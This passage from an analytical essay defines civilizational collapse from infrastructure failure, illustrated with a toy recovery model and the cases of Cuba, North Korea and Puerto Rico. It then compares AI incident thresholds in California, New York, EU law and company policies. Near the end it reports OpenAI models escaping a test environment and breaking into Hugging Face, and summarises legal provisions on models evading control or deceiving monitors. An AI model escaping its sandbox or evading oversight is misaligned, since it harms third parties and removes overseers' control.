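Q can be misleading by itself. In the example above, 100 of 10,000 equally likely futures contain a catastrophe, and 10 of those end in permanent loss. If a new safety measure prevented 50 of the recoverable catastrophes and 2 of the permanent ones, 48 catastrophes would remain, 8 of them permanent, and Q would fall from 90 to about 83 percent. Humanity would look less resilient, even though the overall risk of permanent loss had fallen from 0.1 to 0.08 percent.

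Research on recovery can help estimate Q, but most studies cover only part of it. Rodriguez's essay, for example, considers extinction within a generation. Even if humanity had a 99 percent chance of avoiding extinction after a particular catastrophe, Q could be far lower, because the survivors might never rebuild.

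## Combining breadth, duration, restart capacity and irreversibility

Whether people can rebuild after a failure depends on how much failed, how long it stayed down and what they have left to restart with. A definition of collapse has to combine these dimensions with irreversibility. An analyst could set a threshold for each dimension and count a failure as collapse only if it meets every threshold, combine the dimensions into a weighted score, or treat them as steps in a causal process.

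### Thresholds, scores and causes

Cumming and Peterson require all of their criteria for collapse to hold at once, and the same method would work for the four dimensions here. It prevents an extreme value on one dimension from making up for a low value on another. A worldwide blackout would not count as a collapse if engineers could end it in a day. But the dimensions overlap, since an irreversible loss is always a long one. Officials managing a blackout would also want to know how one that is only broad at first could later become irreversible, and thresholds don't explain that.

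A weighted score allows for degrees, but its result depends heavily on the weights. The table rates two invented failures from 0 to 10 on each dimension.

| Failure | Breadth | Duration | Lost restart capacity | Irreversibility | Score with equal weights | Score with 70% of the weight on breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide outage of a month, no damage | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
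| Small town that loses every service for good | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 3.0 |

Neither failure is a civilizational collapse, yet each scores high under one set of weights. A score like this could help a government decide which risks to prepare for first. It is a poor definition of collapse because it lets breadth make up for an intact capacity to restart.

The causal account has four premises:

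1. A wide enough failure removes outside help.
2. A long enough failure uses up stored supplies.
3. A society with neither help nor supplies loses its capacity to restart.
4. A society that cannot restart its services will find the loss hard to reverse.

This account explains how an infrastructure failure could become a collapse, but the definition depends only on the end state. An infrastructure failure has become a collapse when most people in a society can no longer meet their basic needs by any means, and the shortage will last at least a year because repairs, including those by outsiders, are too slow relative to new losses. The definition therefore requires breadth within the society, while disruption beyond its borders matters only because it reduces the help available.

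### Objections to the four premises

Societies have usually lost outside help for political reasons, not because their neighbours had failed too. North Korea lost its cheap Soviet oil in the early 1990s, when the rest of the world had plenty. According to The Straits Times' *‘Agony’ in Cuba amid third nationwide blackout in six months* (2026), US President Donald Trump cut off Cuba's oil supplies in January 2026, when the island was already struggling to supply electricity. These cases don't refute the premise about breadth, since a worldwide failure would still leave nobody to help, but they show that a society can lose help without a wide failure. An analyst should therefore count only the help that reaches the society.

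The premise about supplies leaves out what people can produce during an outage. Stocks run out only if people use them faster than they replace them, and people can ration, grow food or switch fuels. Cubans did all three in the 1990s. But substitutes can cause new problems. When North Koreans ran short of coal, they burned wood and crop waste, which made the soil less fertile. Farmers replaced some of their tractors with oxen, which compete with people for food, as Friedrichs (2012) pointed out in *Peak Oil Futures*.

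There is more evidence against the premise about restart capacity, at least for electricity. Cuba's operators have repeatedly restarted their national grid in 2026 with very little fuel. News outlets count the collapses differently. CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* reported at least six between January and 18 September, while The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026) counted eight by mid-October. The blackout in early August lasted 36 hours, according to Jamaica Observer's *Cuba says electric grid reconnected after nationwide blackout* (2026). Evidently a country can keep the ability to restart its grid through months of severe shortage. Keeping the grid running afterwards is harder. The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026) reported that a line failure on 25 October cut off two eastern provinces while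 the island was short of more than 1,700 megawatts.

North Korea is better evidence for this premise because the shortage there damaged industry as a whole. *Fuel and Famine* (Williams, Von Hippel and Hayes, 2000) described a loop in which factories needed coal to make steel and spare parts, railways needed the steel and parts to run coal trains, and the factories needed those trains to bring their coal. The same kind of circular dependence can stop a grid from restarting, but in North Korea it took effect over years and reduced output without stopping it entirely.

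One objection to the last premise is that people may find a way to meet their needs without the old services, or rebuild quickly once the cause of the disruption is gone. One study that Cumming and Peterson reviewed looked at eight poor countries whose economies had shrunk for years, including Uganda, Mozambique and Cambodia. It argued that recovery can be rapid if the causes of the decline are removed and the factories and farms are idle rather than gone. Recovery was slower where foreign money was inadequate. This is a good reason to doubt that one country's losses would be permanent, but it is less reassuring about a global failure, in which there would be no foreign money.

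### An illustrative model

A simple equation can show how these premises might fit together. The model below is illustrative and uncalibrated, meaning that its numbers come from no real society and its results are not forecasts. Let x be the share of normal service that is working, from 0 to 1, with time in months:

dx/dt = r·x²(1 − x) − d·x + h(1 − x)

The left-hand side is how fast service grows or shrinks. The term with r is repair by the society itself. It includes (1 − x) because people can repair only what is broken, and x² because each repair needs two working services at once, such as electricity and transport. If each service works in a random half of all places, both work in only a quarter of them, and if each works in a random 10 percent, both work in only 1 percent. The term with d is wear, which breaks a fixed share of the working service every month. The term with h is outside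 help, which restores a fixed share of the missing service every month.

With r = 1, d = 0.09 and no outside help, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(x − 0.1)(0.9 − x)

Service stops changing at 0, 10 and 90 percent. Between 10 and 90 percent, repair outpaces wear and service climbs towards 90 percent, but below 10 percent, wear outpaces repair and service falls to zero. At 15 percent, for example, the society repairs about 1.9 percentage points of service a month and loses about 1.4. At 5 percent, it repairs about 0.24 points a month and loses 0.45.

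| Starting level | Outside help (h) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | Reaches 80% in about 17 months, then approaches 90% |
| 11% | 0 | Reaches 80% in about 34 months |
| 5% | 0 | Falls to 1% in about 25 months, then towards zero |
| 0% | 0.01 | Reaches 80% in about two and a half years |
| 0% | 0.0023 | Reaches 80% in roughly 35 years |
| 0% | 0.002 | Stalls at about 3% |

Outside help can start a recovery from nothing only if it restores more than about 0.22 percent of the missing service a month (h = 0.0022). Below that rate, recovery stalls at 5 percent or less. Just above it, at h = 0.0023, the society needs about 33 years to reach 10 percent, then little more than two years to reach 80 percent. An observer in year 30 could easily conclude that the loss was permanent, although recovery was only a few years away.

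Small populations in nature can behave similarly. Cumming and Peterson describe honeybee colonies, which need enough foragers and defenders to survive. More bees mean more recruits and fewer deaths, so a hive that shrinks below a critical size dies out, whatever made it shrink. Schunck and colleagues derived tipping points for their simulated society of labourers and administrators. These examples show that tipping points are an ordinary idea, but they don't show that a real society has one.

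### What the model leaves out

The 10 percent dividing line comes from the assumption that repair depends on x squared. If repair needed only one working service, the term would be r·x(1 − x), and the society would recover from any level above zero without help. Starting from 5 percent, it would reach 80 percent in about five months. A real society probably falls between the two versions, because working services are not scattered at random and crews try to restore power, water and phones to the same places. The "community enclaves" that NIAC recommended would group services this way deliberately, which would make a tipping point less likely in the model.

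The model also leaves out stored supplies. If it assumed no outside help, it would predict that Spain and Portugal never recovered from their 2025 blackout. The equation is therefore useful only for the period after stored supplies have run out.

Several other omissions could change the results in either direction. The model has only one kind of service, so losing water counts the same as losing television. It also leaves out death, migration, conflict and learning. People invent substitutes, which would raise r, while skilled workers may emigrate, which would lower it. Outside help stays constant in the model, but in practice donors lose interest or become more generous. Because the model is a single equation with fixed coefficients, it cannot produce repeated rises and falls like those of Cuba's grid in 2026.

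### A worldwide outage of one week

Some cases are difficult for the combined definition, and the simplest is a worldwide power failure that lasts seven days. Its breadth would mean that no outside help was available. Phone networks and many hospitals would run out of backup power, and very many people could die.

A shortage that ended within days would not be a collapse. Officials could not know on the third day that it would end so soon, so they would have to judge from what they could check, such as whether the power stations were damaged and how much fuel the black-start stations had left.

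### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Puerto Rico's blackout was much narrower but lasted far longer, about 11 months for the last customers. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the hurricane and its aftermath caused 2,975 extra deaths by the end of February 2018. The population fell by about 4 percent in the year to July 2018, mostly because people left for the US mainland.

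The island's outage was too small to eliminate outside help, but distance and a late request for mutual aid had much the same effect. Residents experienced a catastrophic outage because the help they received was inadequate for months.

Puerto Rico's 2017 blackout was not a collapse by the combined definition. Repairs outpaced new losses, and just over half of customers had power again by the end of December 2017. In the meantime, generators and shipments of food and water met many people's needs, and the government continued to function. Puerto Rico recovered only in a limited sense, however, because the restored grid was unreliable. Blackouts cut off power to nearly the whole island on 31 December 2024 and again in April 2025.

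### Cuba and North Korea after Soviet oil

Cuba and North Korea both depended on cheap Soviet oil and lost it at the start of the 1990s. The breakdowns that followed are the closest modern cases to the causal account, because the shortages lasted for years in countries with industry, cities and mechanised farms. Cumming and Peterson noted in 2017 that researchers had done relatively little work on these breakdowns.

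North Korea's supplies of coal, oil products and electricity all fell by more than half after 1990, according to Williams and colleagues. By 1996, road and rail freight was at 40 percent of its 1990 level and iron and steel production at 36 percent. The national grid had broken up into separate parts. Farms had 20 to 30 percent of the fertiliser they needed and used their machinery 70 to 80 percent less. Three major irrigation pumping stations each averaged nearly 600 power failures a year, according to UN experts who examined their records. Grain production fell from 8 million tonnes in 1990 to 2.5 million in 1996, about half of what the country needed for bare subsistence.

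Hundreds of thousands of people starved. Friedrichs estimates 600,000 to 1 million deaths between 1995 and 1998, or 3 to 5 percent of the population. An older estimate from the United States Institute of Peace is 2 to 3 million deaths from 1994 to 1998.

The energy shortage was one of several causes. Floods in 1995 and 1996 ruined crops, filled coal mines with water and damaged hydroelectric turbines, and a drought followed in 1997. How the government divided the remaining diesel also mattered. Annual supplies fell from 750,000 tonnes to about 300,000, but the army's share fell only from 200,000 to 160,000. That left about 140,000 tonnes for everyone else, roughly what farming alone needed.

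Cuba had a similar shock, which Friedrichs argues was even more sudden. Its fuel imports fell by 71 percent between 1989 and 1993, according to a CIA estimate. Factories stopped, buses disappeared, and the average Cuban's intake of protein and fat fell well below basic needs. But there was no mass starvation. Friedrichs attributes this mainly to close-knit neighbourhoods and extended families, which shared what they had and turned vacant land into gardens. About 15 percent of farmers had stayed on their own plots or in private cooperatives after the revolution, and they still knew how to farm with little fuel or fertiliser. Tourism, money from relatives abroad, foreign aid and a warm climate also helped.

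The comparison between Cuba and North Korea is persuasive evidence that a country can lose most of its fuel imports without a famine. The evidence that community spirit made the difference is weaker, because Cuba may have lost less energy than North Korea. Friedrichs cites a US government estimate that Cuban oil consumption fell by only 20 percent between 1989 and 1992. North Korea also has colder winters and suffered floods.

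By the combined definition, North Korea probably did collapse in the mid-1990s. It could not feed its people from its own farms, new losses outpaced repairs, and the shortage lasted for years. Williams and colleagues estimated that completely repairing the energy system would take twenty years and cost $20 billion to $50 billion. By definitions based on state failure, North Korea did not collapse, because the government never lost control. A government with different priorities might have fed more people, which is a reasonable argument that the country's capacity was greater than its performance. However, moving all of the army's diesel to the farms would not have repaired the fertiliser factories or the railways.

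Outside help ended the worst of the starvation without restoring the systems that had failed. Food aid cost around $300 million a year in the late 1990s. Williams and colleagues calculated that a similar sum could buy the fertiliser, fuel and electricity needed to bring harvests back above subsistence level. In the model, food aid adds nothing to h, which counts only help that restores service.

Cuba in the 1990s is a harder case. It would qualify as collapsed under a strict nutritional standard, because most people could not meet that standard for several years. But to exclude ordinary poverty, the definition has to treat "basic needs" as what people require to survive in reasonable health, and Cuba would not qualify on that basis. Conditions improved in the second half of the decade, and Cuban oil discoveries and subsidised oil from Venezuela later helped.

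Cuba's present crisis looks like a catastrophic outage that could become a collapse. Rodríguez (2026), in *Cuba quantifies impact of US oil blockade on children's health*, reported power cuts of more than 20 hours and a state media claim that the survival rate of children with cancer had fallen from 85 to 65 percent. State media also said that 300 of the 395 essential medicines made on the island were unavailable. The Cuban government has an interest in emphasising harm from the blockade, but the UN's human rights chief also said that US pressure had crippled medical services and raised infant mortality (South China Morning Post, *UN slams ‘unacceptable’ US sanctions causing child deaths in Cuba*, 2026). These reports show severe and growing harm, but they do not establish that most Cubans have lost the means to survive, or that the loss would continue if fuel deliveries resumed.

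### Slow decay over 60 years

A society could also lose its services so gradually that no single year looked like a disaster. Cumming and Peterson's speed criterion would exclude a 60-year fall, but the combined definition follows Steel and colleagues in setting no limit on speed. People who have no safe water and no prospect of getting any are in the same position however quickly earlier generations lost it.

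In the model, slow decay can end abruptly, which is another reason not to exclude it. If wear rises steadily from 0.09 to 0.25 over 60 years, perhaps because nobody replaces old equipment, the normal level of service falls and the dividing line rises until the two meet.

| Year | Wear (d) | Normal level of service | Level below which service decays to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 90% | 10% |
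| 30 | 0.17 | 78% | 22% |
| 45 | 0.21 | 70% | 30% |
| 60 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |

If a storm knocked out 45 percentage points of service in year 30, the society would be left with 33 percent and would recover. If the same storm hit in year 45, service would drop to 25 percent and the society would not recover. Once wear passes 0.25, service decays to zero even without a storm. A historian might then date the collapse to the storm or to the final few years, although decades of neglect had caused most of the danger.

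### A planned move to simpler systems

A society that deliberately gives up complex systems, as Byzantium arguably did, has not collapsed if its people can still meet their needs. A plan is neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid collapse. Cubans took up low-fuel farming in the 1990s because they had no choice, and they began to drift back to industrial methods when fuel returned, but their gardens still helped to feed them. A government could also announce a "transition" that left most people hungry.

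Steel and colleagues give the more extreme example of an island state whose people all have to leave because of climate change. If no other country admits them and most cannot meet their basic needs, the society has collapsed. If neighbours take them in and provide essential services, the island's government may still dissolve, but its society need not collapse. If the islanders also keep a working government abroad, perhaps funded by selling fishing licences for their old waters, they avoid both the collapse of their society and the loss of their government. A flag, a website and a seat at the UN would not be enough. The island is equally uninhabitable in every case, so the outcome depends on outside help and on what the islanders can still do together.

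### A ladder of four levels

These cases suggest a four-level scale. Each level needs a sign that people could observe at the time, preferably without national statistics, because a failing government may stop publishing them.

| Level | What it means | Sign that a failure has reached this level |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Essential services fail, but local crews and available help can restore them | People lose service, and crews can give a credible date for its return |
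| Catastrophic outage | The failure exceeds the help that arrives and lasts weeks to months or longer | Requests for crews, fuel or equipment go unmet, and many people still lack service after several weeks |
| Collapse | Most people cannot meet their basic needs, and the shortage will last a year or longer | Most people lack food, safe water or shelter by any route, and the number of working pumps, clinics and power stations has barely risen for months |
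| Unrecoverable collapse | The collapse is global, and no later generation regains the lost capacity | None that is conclusive; the best evidence would be a lasting reason why every route to recovery is closed |

The sign of collapse includes the trend in service as well as its level, because a city at 15 percent of normal service and improving is in a very different position from one at the same level and getting worse. Local records can show the trend, as the logs of the North Korean pumping stations did. Trends can still mislead observers. For example, Cuba's grid would appear to be recovering the day after every restart, so observers would need to follow it for months.

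No trend can show that a collapse is unrecoverable. The model society with barely enough outside help stays below 10 percent for more than thirty years before it recovers.

Any such ladder is arguably partly a choice. Nothing special happens when a shortage reaches its 365th day. Similarly, the law treats people differently once they reach the age of majority, although their friends and families notice no change that day. But Cumming and Peterson deny that an observer's choice of what defines a system has to be arbitrary, and some thresholds have a physical basis. Cumming and Peterson suggest that a landscape might stop counting as forest when trees cover less than 45 percent of it, because at about that point random clearing leaves the forest more disconnected than connected.

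If a society had a level of service below which wear outpaced repair, that threshold would be a fact about the society, and researchers could in principle estimate it. The thresholds "most people", "basic needs" and "a year or longer" are closer to conventions, like the age of majority. Changing them would change whether some cases count as collapse, but not others. If the required shortage were two years instead of one, North Korea would still qualify and Puerto Rico still would not. If basic needs included an adequate diet as well as survival, Cuba in the 1990s would also qualify.

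## Thresholds in AI laws and company safety policies

Legislators and AI companies have set their own thresholds, mostly to decide when a developer must report an incident or take extra precautions. Most are defined by deaths or money, and all the numerical ones are far below a global catastrophe. The European Union also considers whether a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible, although it uses "irreversible" in a weak sense.

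### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

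- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not mention infrastructure. An AI agent that shut down a power grid by itself would be committing a cyberattack, so the event would meet the definition if it caused enough deaths or damage. If a human hacker directed the same model at every step, the event would probably not meet it, even if the blackout lasted just as long. SB 53 also covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A specialised program that controls a grid would need far fewer operations to train, so the Act would not apply if it failed.

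Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Some of these incidents are much smaller than a catastrophe, such as a single injury resulting from a loss of control over a frontier model. Deception by a model can count even if nobody is hurt, provided that the model is trying to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

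New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's bill also used a figure of 100 people at one stage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

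The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. The act also specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. Without that rule, a blackout that damaged no equipment could still pass the $1 billion threshold if the power company's shares lost enough value.

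### What the EU means by "irreversible"

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. These include death, serious harm to people's health, to property or to the environment, and "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains both adjectives. A disruption can be serious if it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activities. Almost any large blackout would disrupt economic activities, so "irreversible" has to exclude most of the ordinary ones. To judge whether a disruption is irreversible, the Commission recommends considering whether it:

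- requires people to rebuild physical infrastructure, or destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available
- contaminates water, soil or air
- destroys or corrupts essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, that nobody can reliably restore
- permanently disables a critical site, such as a power substation, that would take years to repair or replace
- destroys a satellite that would typically take years to replace.

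Engineers could eventually reverse most of these losses. The Commission uses "irreversible" to mean something close to "beyond present means", the weakest sense in which researchers use the word. The loss of a port that needed a year of rebuilding could qualify, although nobody would expect it to outlast a generation.

The list also does not clearly distinguish between equipment and services. The Act refers to disruption of the infrastructure's operation, but several items on the list describe the loss of equipment. After gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, operators rerouted electricity and avoided a major blackout. If an AI system had caused the same damage, a regulator assessing the transformers might call it irreversible, while one assessing customers' electricity supply would find little disruption.

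Neither the Act nor the draft guidance sets a minimum for how widespread an infrastructure disruption must be, so the permanent loss of a single substation might qualify. If an AI system had caused the 2025 Iberian blackout, the infrastructure rule would probably not have applied despite the blackout's breadth, because most of the equipment was undamaged and power returned within a day. The blackout would still have been a serious incident because people died.

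The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay, but the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a reasonable suspicion of one, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers who lack some of the required information must report what they know and note what is missing.

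The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that help run critical infrastructure. Providers again have two days to report an irreversible disruption, and the Commission wants an initial report even if they do not yet know whether it is irreversible. This is sensible because engineers may need more than two days to inspect every damaged transformer.

This duty does not apply until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The bank still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the guidance covers only high-risk systems, so it is at most an indirect guide to what "irreversible" means for a company that reports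 under the code of practice.

### What companies call severe harm

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that AI companies' own safety policies served as a foundation for these laws. But OpenAI's threshold is much higher than California's. Its *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover many smaller harms.

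OpenAI refers to "economic damage", while California's SB 53 refers to "damage to, or loss of, property". The difference could matter a great deal in a blackout, when a factory may lose a week of output without any harm to its machines. OpenAI's wording seems to include that lost output, but a court applying SB 53 might not count it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates its practices to California's law and the EU's code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk to include foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law.

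Anthropic's equivalent term is "catastrophic risk". The April 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes itself as a voluntary framework for managing such risks. The first version, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of the devastation the company had in mind. Anthropic has since rewritten much of the policy, so the example is better evidence of what the company originally meant than of how it would classify an incident today.

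Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to address "severe risks" from the most capable models. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes further precautions. A commentary on the policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but criticises its dependence on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

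### Capability ratings

OpenAI also rates its models by capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra this rating, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that its tests on a simulated company network supported the rating.

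A rating like this describes what a model can do. The size and duration of the harm also depend on who uses the model, which systems they attack, and how well the owners of those systems can respond. Suppose attackers use the same model, with the same rating, to shut down the control systems of two national grids. In one country, staff drive to the substations and restore power by hand within six hours, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015. In the other, nobody remembers how to do this, the generators needed to restart the grid have no fuel, and the blackout lasts for weeks.

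Major disruption can also occur without any dangerous capability. A programming error caused the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024. An AI system that wrote or approved a similar update could do as much damage, even if it was bad at hacking.

Ratings are still useful because developers can test a model before anyone misuses it, whereas they cannot count deaths in advance. SB 53 combines the two approaches by defining a catastrophe in terms of deaths and property damage and requiring large developers to publish how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause one. But a "Critical" rating alone does not show that a model could cause a collapse. That also depends on fuel, spare parts, outside help and what people can do without the failed services.

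### How far the thresholds lie below a global catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' standard for a global catastrophe, a tenth of humanity, is equivalent to 800 million deaths today. California's threshold is 50 people, so the ratio is

800,000,000 ÷ 50 = 16,000,000

A global catastrophe by this standard is therefore 16 million times as large as the incident California's legislators had in mind. The table gives the corresponding ratio for each of the other thresholds, taking "thousands" to mean 2,000.

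| Threshold | Deaths or injuries | Money | Breadth, duration and restart capacity | Reversibility | How many times smaller than 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage | Not measured | Not measured | 16 million |
| RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage | Not measured | Not measured | 16 million |
| EU AI Act, harm to people | 1 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 800 million |
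| EU AI Act, disruption of infrastructure | Not measured | Not measured | No minimum breadth or duration; draft guidance considers how soon people can replace equipment | Must be irreversible | No ratio |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not measured | Not measured | About 400,000 |
| Anthropic, example from 2023 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not measured | Not measured | About 400,000 |
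| Capability levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Measure what a model can do | – | – | – | No ratio |

The gap is smaller when measured against Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 standard of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. California's thresholds are 200,000 times lower for deaths and 10,000 times lower for financial losses. OpenAI's are about 5,000 times lower for deaths but only 50 times lower for financial losses, if "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion.

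A disaster can pass even OpenAI's threshold without coming close to a collapse. Hurricane Maria did, with nearly 3,000 estimated deaths in Puerto Rico. A one-day worldwide blackout probably would too, since it would kill about 28,000 people at the death rate of the Iberian blackout. All of these numerical thresholds can therefore be met by a disruption, the lowest level of the four-level scale.

### The case for low thresholds

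A reporting law with a threshold of 800 million deaths would be useless, because the regulator would learn nothing until the catastrophe had happened. Smaller incidents are more frequent, and some may show what could cause a larger one. The Commission's draft guidance lists early warning as the first purpose of the EU's reporting duty. Under the code of practice, companies should also report patterns connected with an incident, including data on near misses.

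The right threshold also depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation is far higher because he chose it to mark when drastic surveillance and policing would be justified. A company that reports an incident unnecessarily wastes some staff time, so it makes sense to demand much less harm before requiring a report than before changing how a whole society is governed. But a reporting threshold can also be too low, because officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss the important ones. The Commission made this point when it argued for limiting the reporting duty to serious incidents.

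Low thresholds are also easier to verify, at least in an explosion or a plane crash, where investigators can usually count the dead within days. Deaths from a blackout are harder to count. The official death toll of the Iberian blackout was well under California's threshold of more than 50 deaths, but in a careful statistical study, Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated 28 to 300 extra deaths in Spain, a range too wide to show whether the threshold had been met. The study appeared the following year, long after the 15 days that California allows for a report. SB 53 lets developers amend their reports, but a developer who relied on the official count might never have filed one.

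Even a low threshold can exclude incidents that would be useful warnings if it counts only certain kinds of harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) used the case to argue for better rules on sharing information. Because there were no known injuries, the break-in could count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it had caused more than $1 billion in property damage or met the law's conditions for deception.

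It is also unclear which incidents AI companies must report under EU law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in but might not cover future incidents. A Commission spokesperson later confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

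### What deaths and dollars leave out

The main objection to thresholds based on deaths and money is that they don't measure whether a society could recover. If an AI agent caused a train crash that killed 60 people, it would pass California's threshold, even though the railway might be running again the next day. If an agent instead destroyed 100 large transformers worth $5 million each, the property damage would be $500 million, half of California's threshold, and deaths might stay below 50 for the first few days while hospitals ran on generators. Yet the region could wait more than two years for new transformers. The EU's infrastructure rule would probably apply on the first day, because replacements are not readily available.

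California's law also does not cover cumulative harm, because it requires that the harm come from a "single incident." Ten separate failures that each killed 20 people would not count as a catastrophe, even if together they exhausted the repair crews and spare parts that a society needs to recover.

For incidents that developers report, a reporting law arguably does not need to define collapse, because officials can investigate further once they know about the incident. California and New York require their reporting systems to collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. To help investigators, the states could also ask which services stopped, whether equipment was damaged, and when the operator expects to restore service. The power or water company could usually answer these questions even if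 the AI developer could not.

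## Which threshold the arguments about AI and infrastructure depend on

Lawmakers mostly count deaths and financial losses, but writers who warn about AI in infrastructure tend to worry about how many systems could fail together, whether people could still run them, and whether anyone could undo the change. Their warnings can sound alike, but they depend on different thresholds and so need different evidence.

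### What each position depends on

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, that AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in during a failure or to undo the adoption of AI later. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems that they still have. Their argument is mainly about restart capacity, because it concerns what people could still do for themselves. They also warn that undoing the adoption of AI could become prohibitively costly, but that is irreversibility only in the weakest sense.

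*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures that could arise when many AI agents interact into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also warns that agents built on similar models could all fail in the same way at once. One precedent is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe out about $1 trillion in share value within minutes, most of which was regained within the hour. Applied to infrastructure, this argument depends on the threshold for breadth, meaning how much fails at once.

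The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasted a sudden AI takeover with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms slowly weaken a society's economy and politics until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger might be an event that the same society could once have survived, such as a storm that hits a power grid after decades of neglect. Her conclusion depends on the collapse being irreversible, but most of her argument is about how a society loses the ability to recover.

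*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over governments and companies even if infrastructure keeps working. These institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, governments and companies may stop responding to what people want, and people may be unable to regain their influence. The argument depends entirely on irreversibility, because a loss of influence that voters could reverse at the next election would not be an existential catastrophe.

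The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) were more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They recommended building resilience now so that society can deal better with surprises. They also opposed restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because this would create single points of failure. Their optimism depends on people staying able to recover.

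| Position | What society would lose | Threshold it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Many systems at once | Breadth |
| Pendleton and colleagues | People's ability to step in | Restart capacity |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Little, if it prepares | Restart capacity, which they expect society can keep |
| Kasirzadeh | Resilience, and then civilization | Irreversibility, after a loss of restart capacity |
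| Kulveit and colleagues | Influence over its own future | Irreversibility, with no outage needed |

### The outages of November 2026

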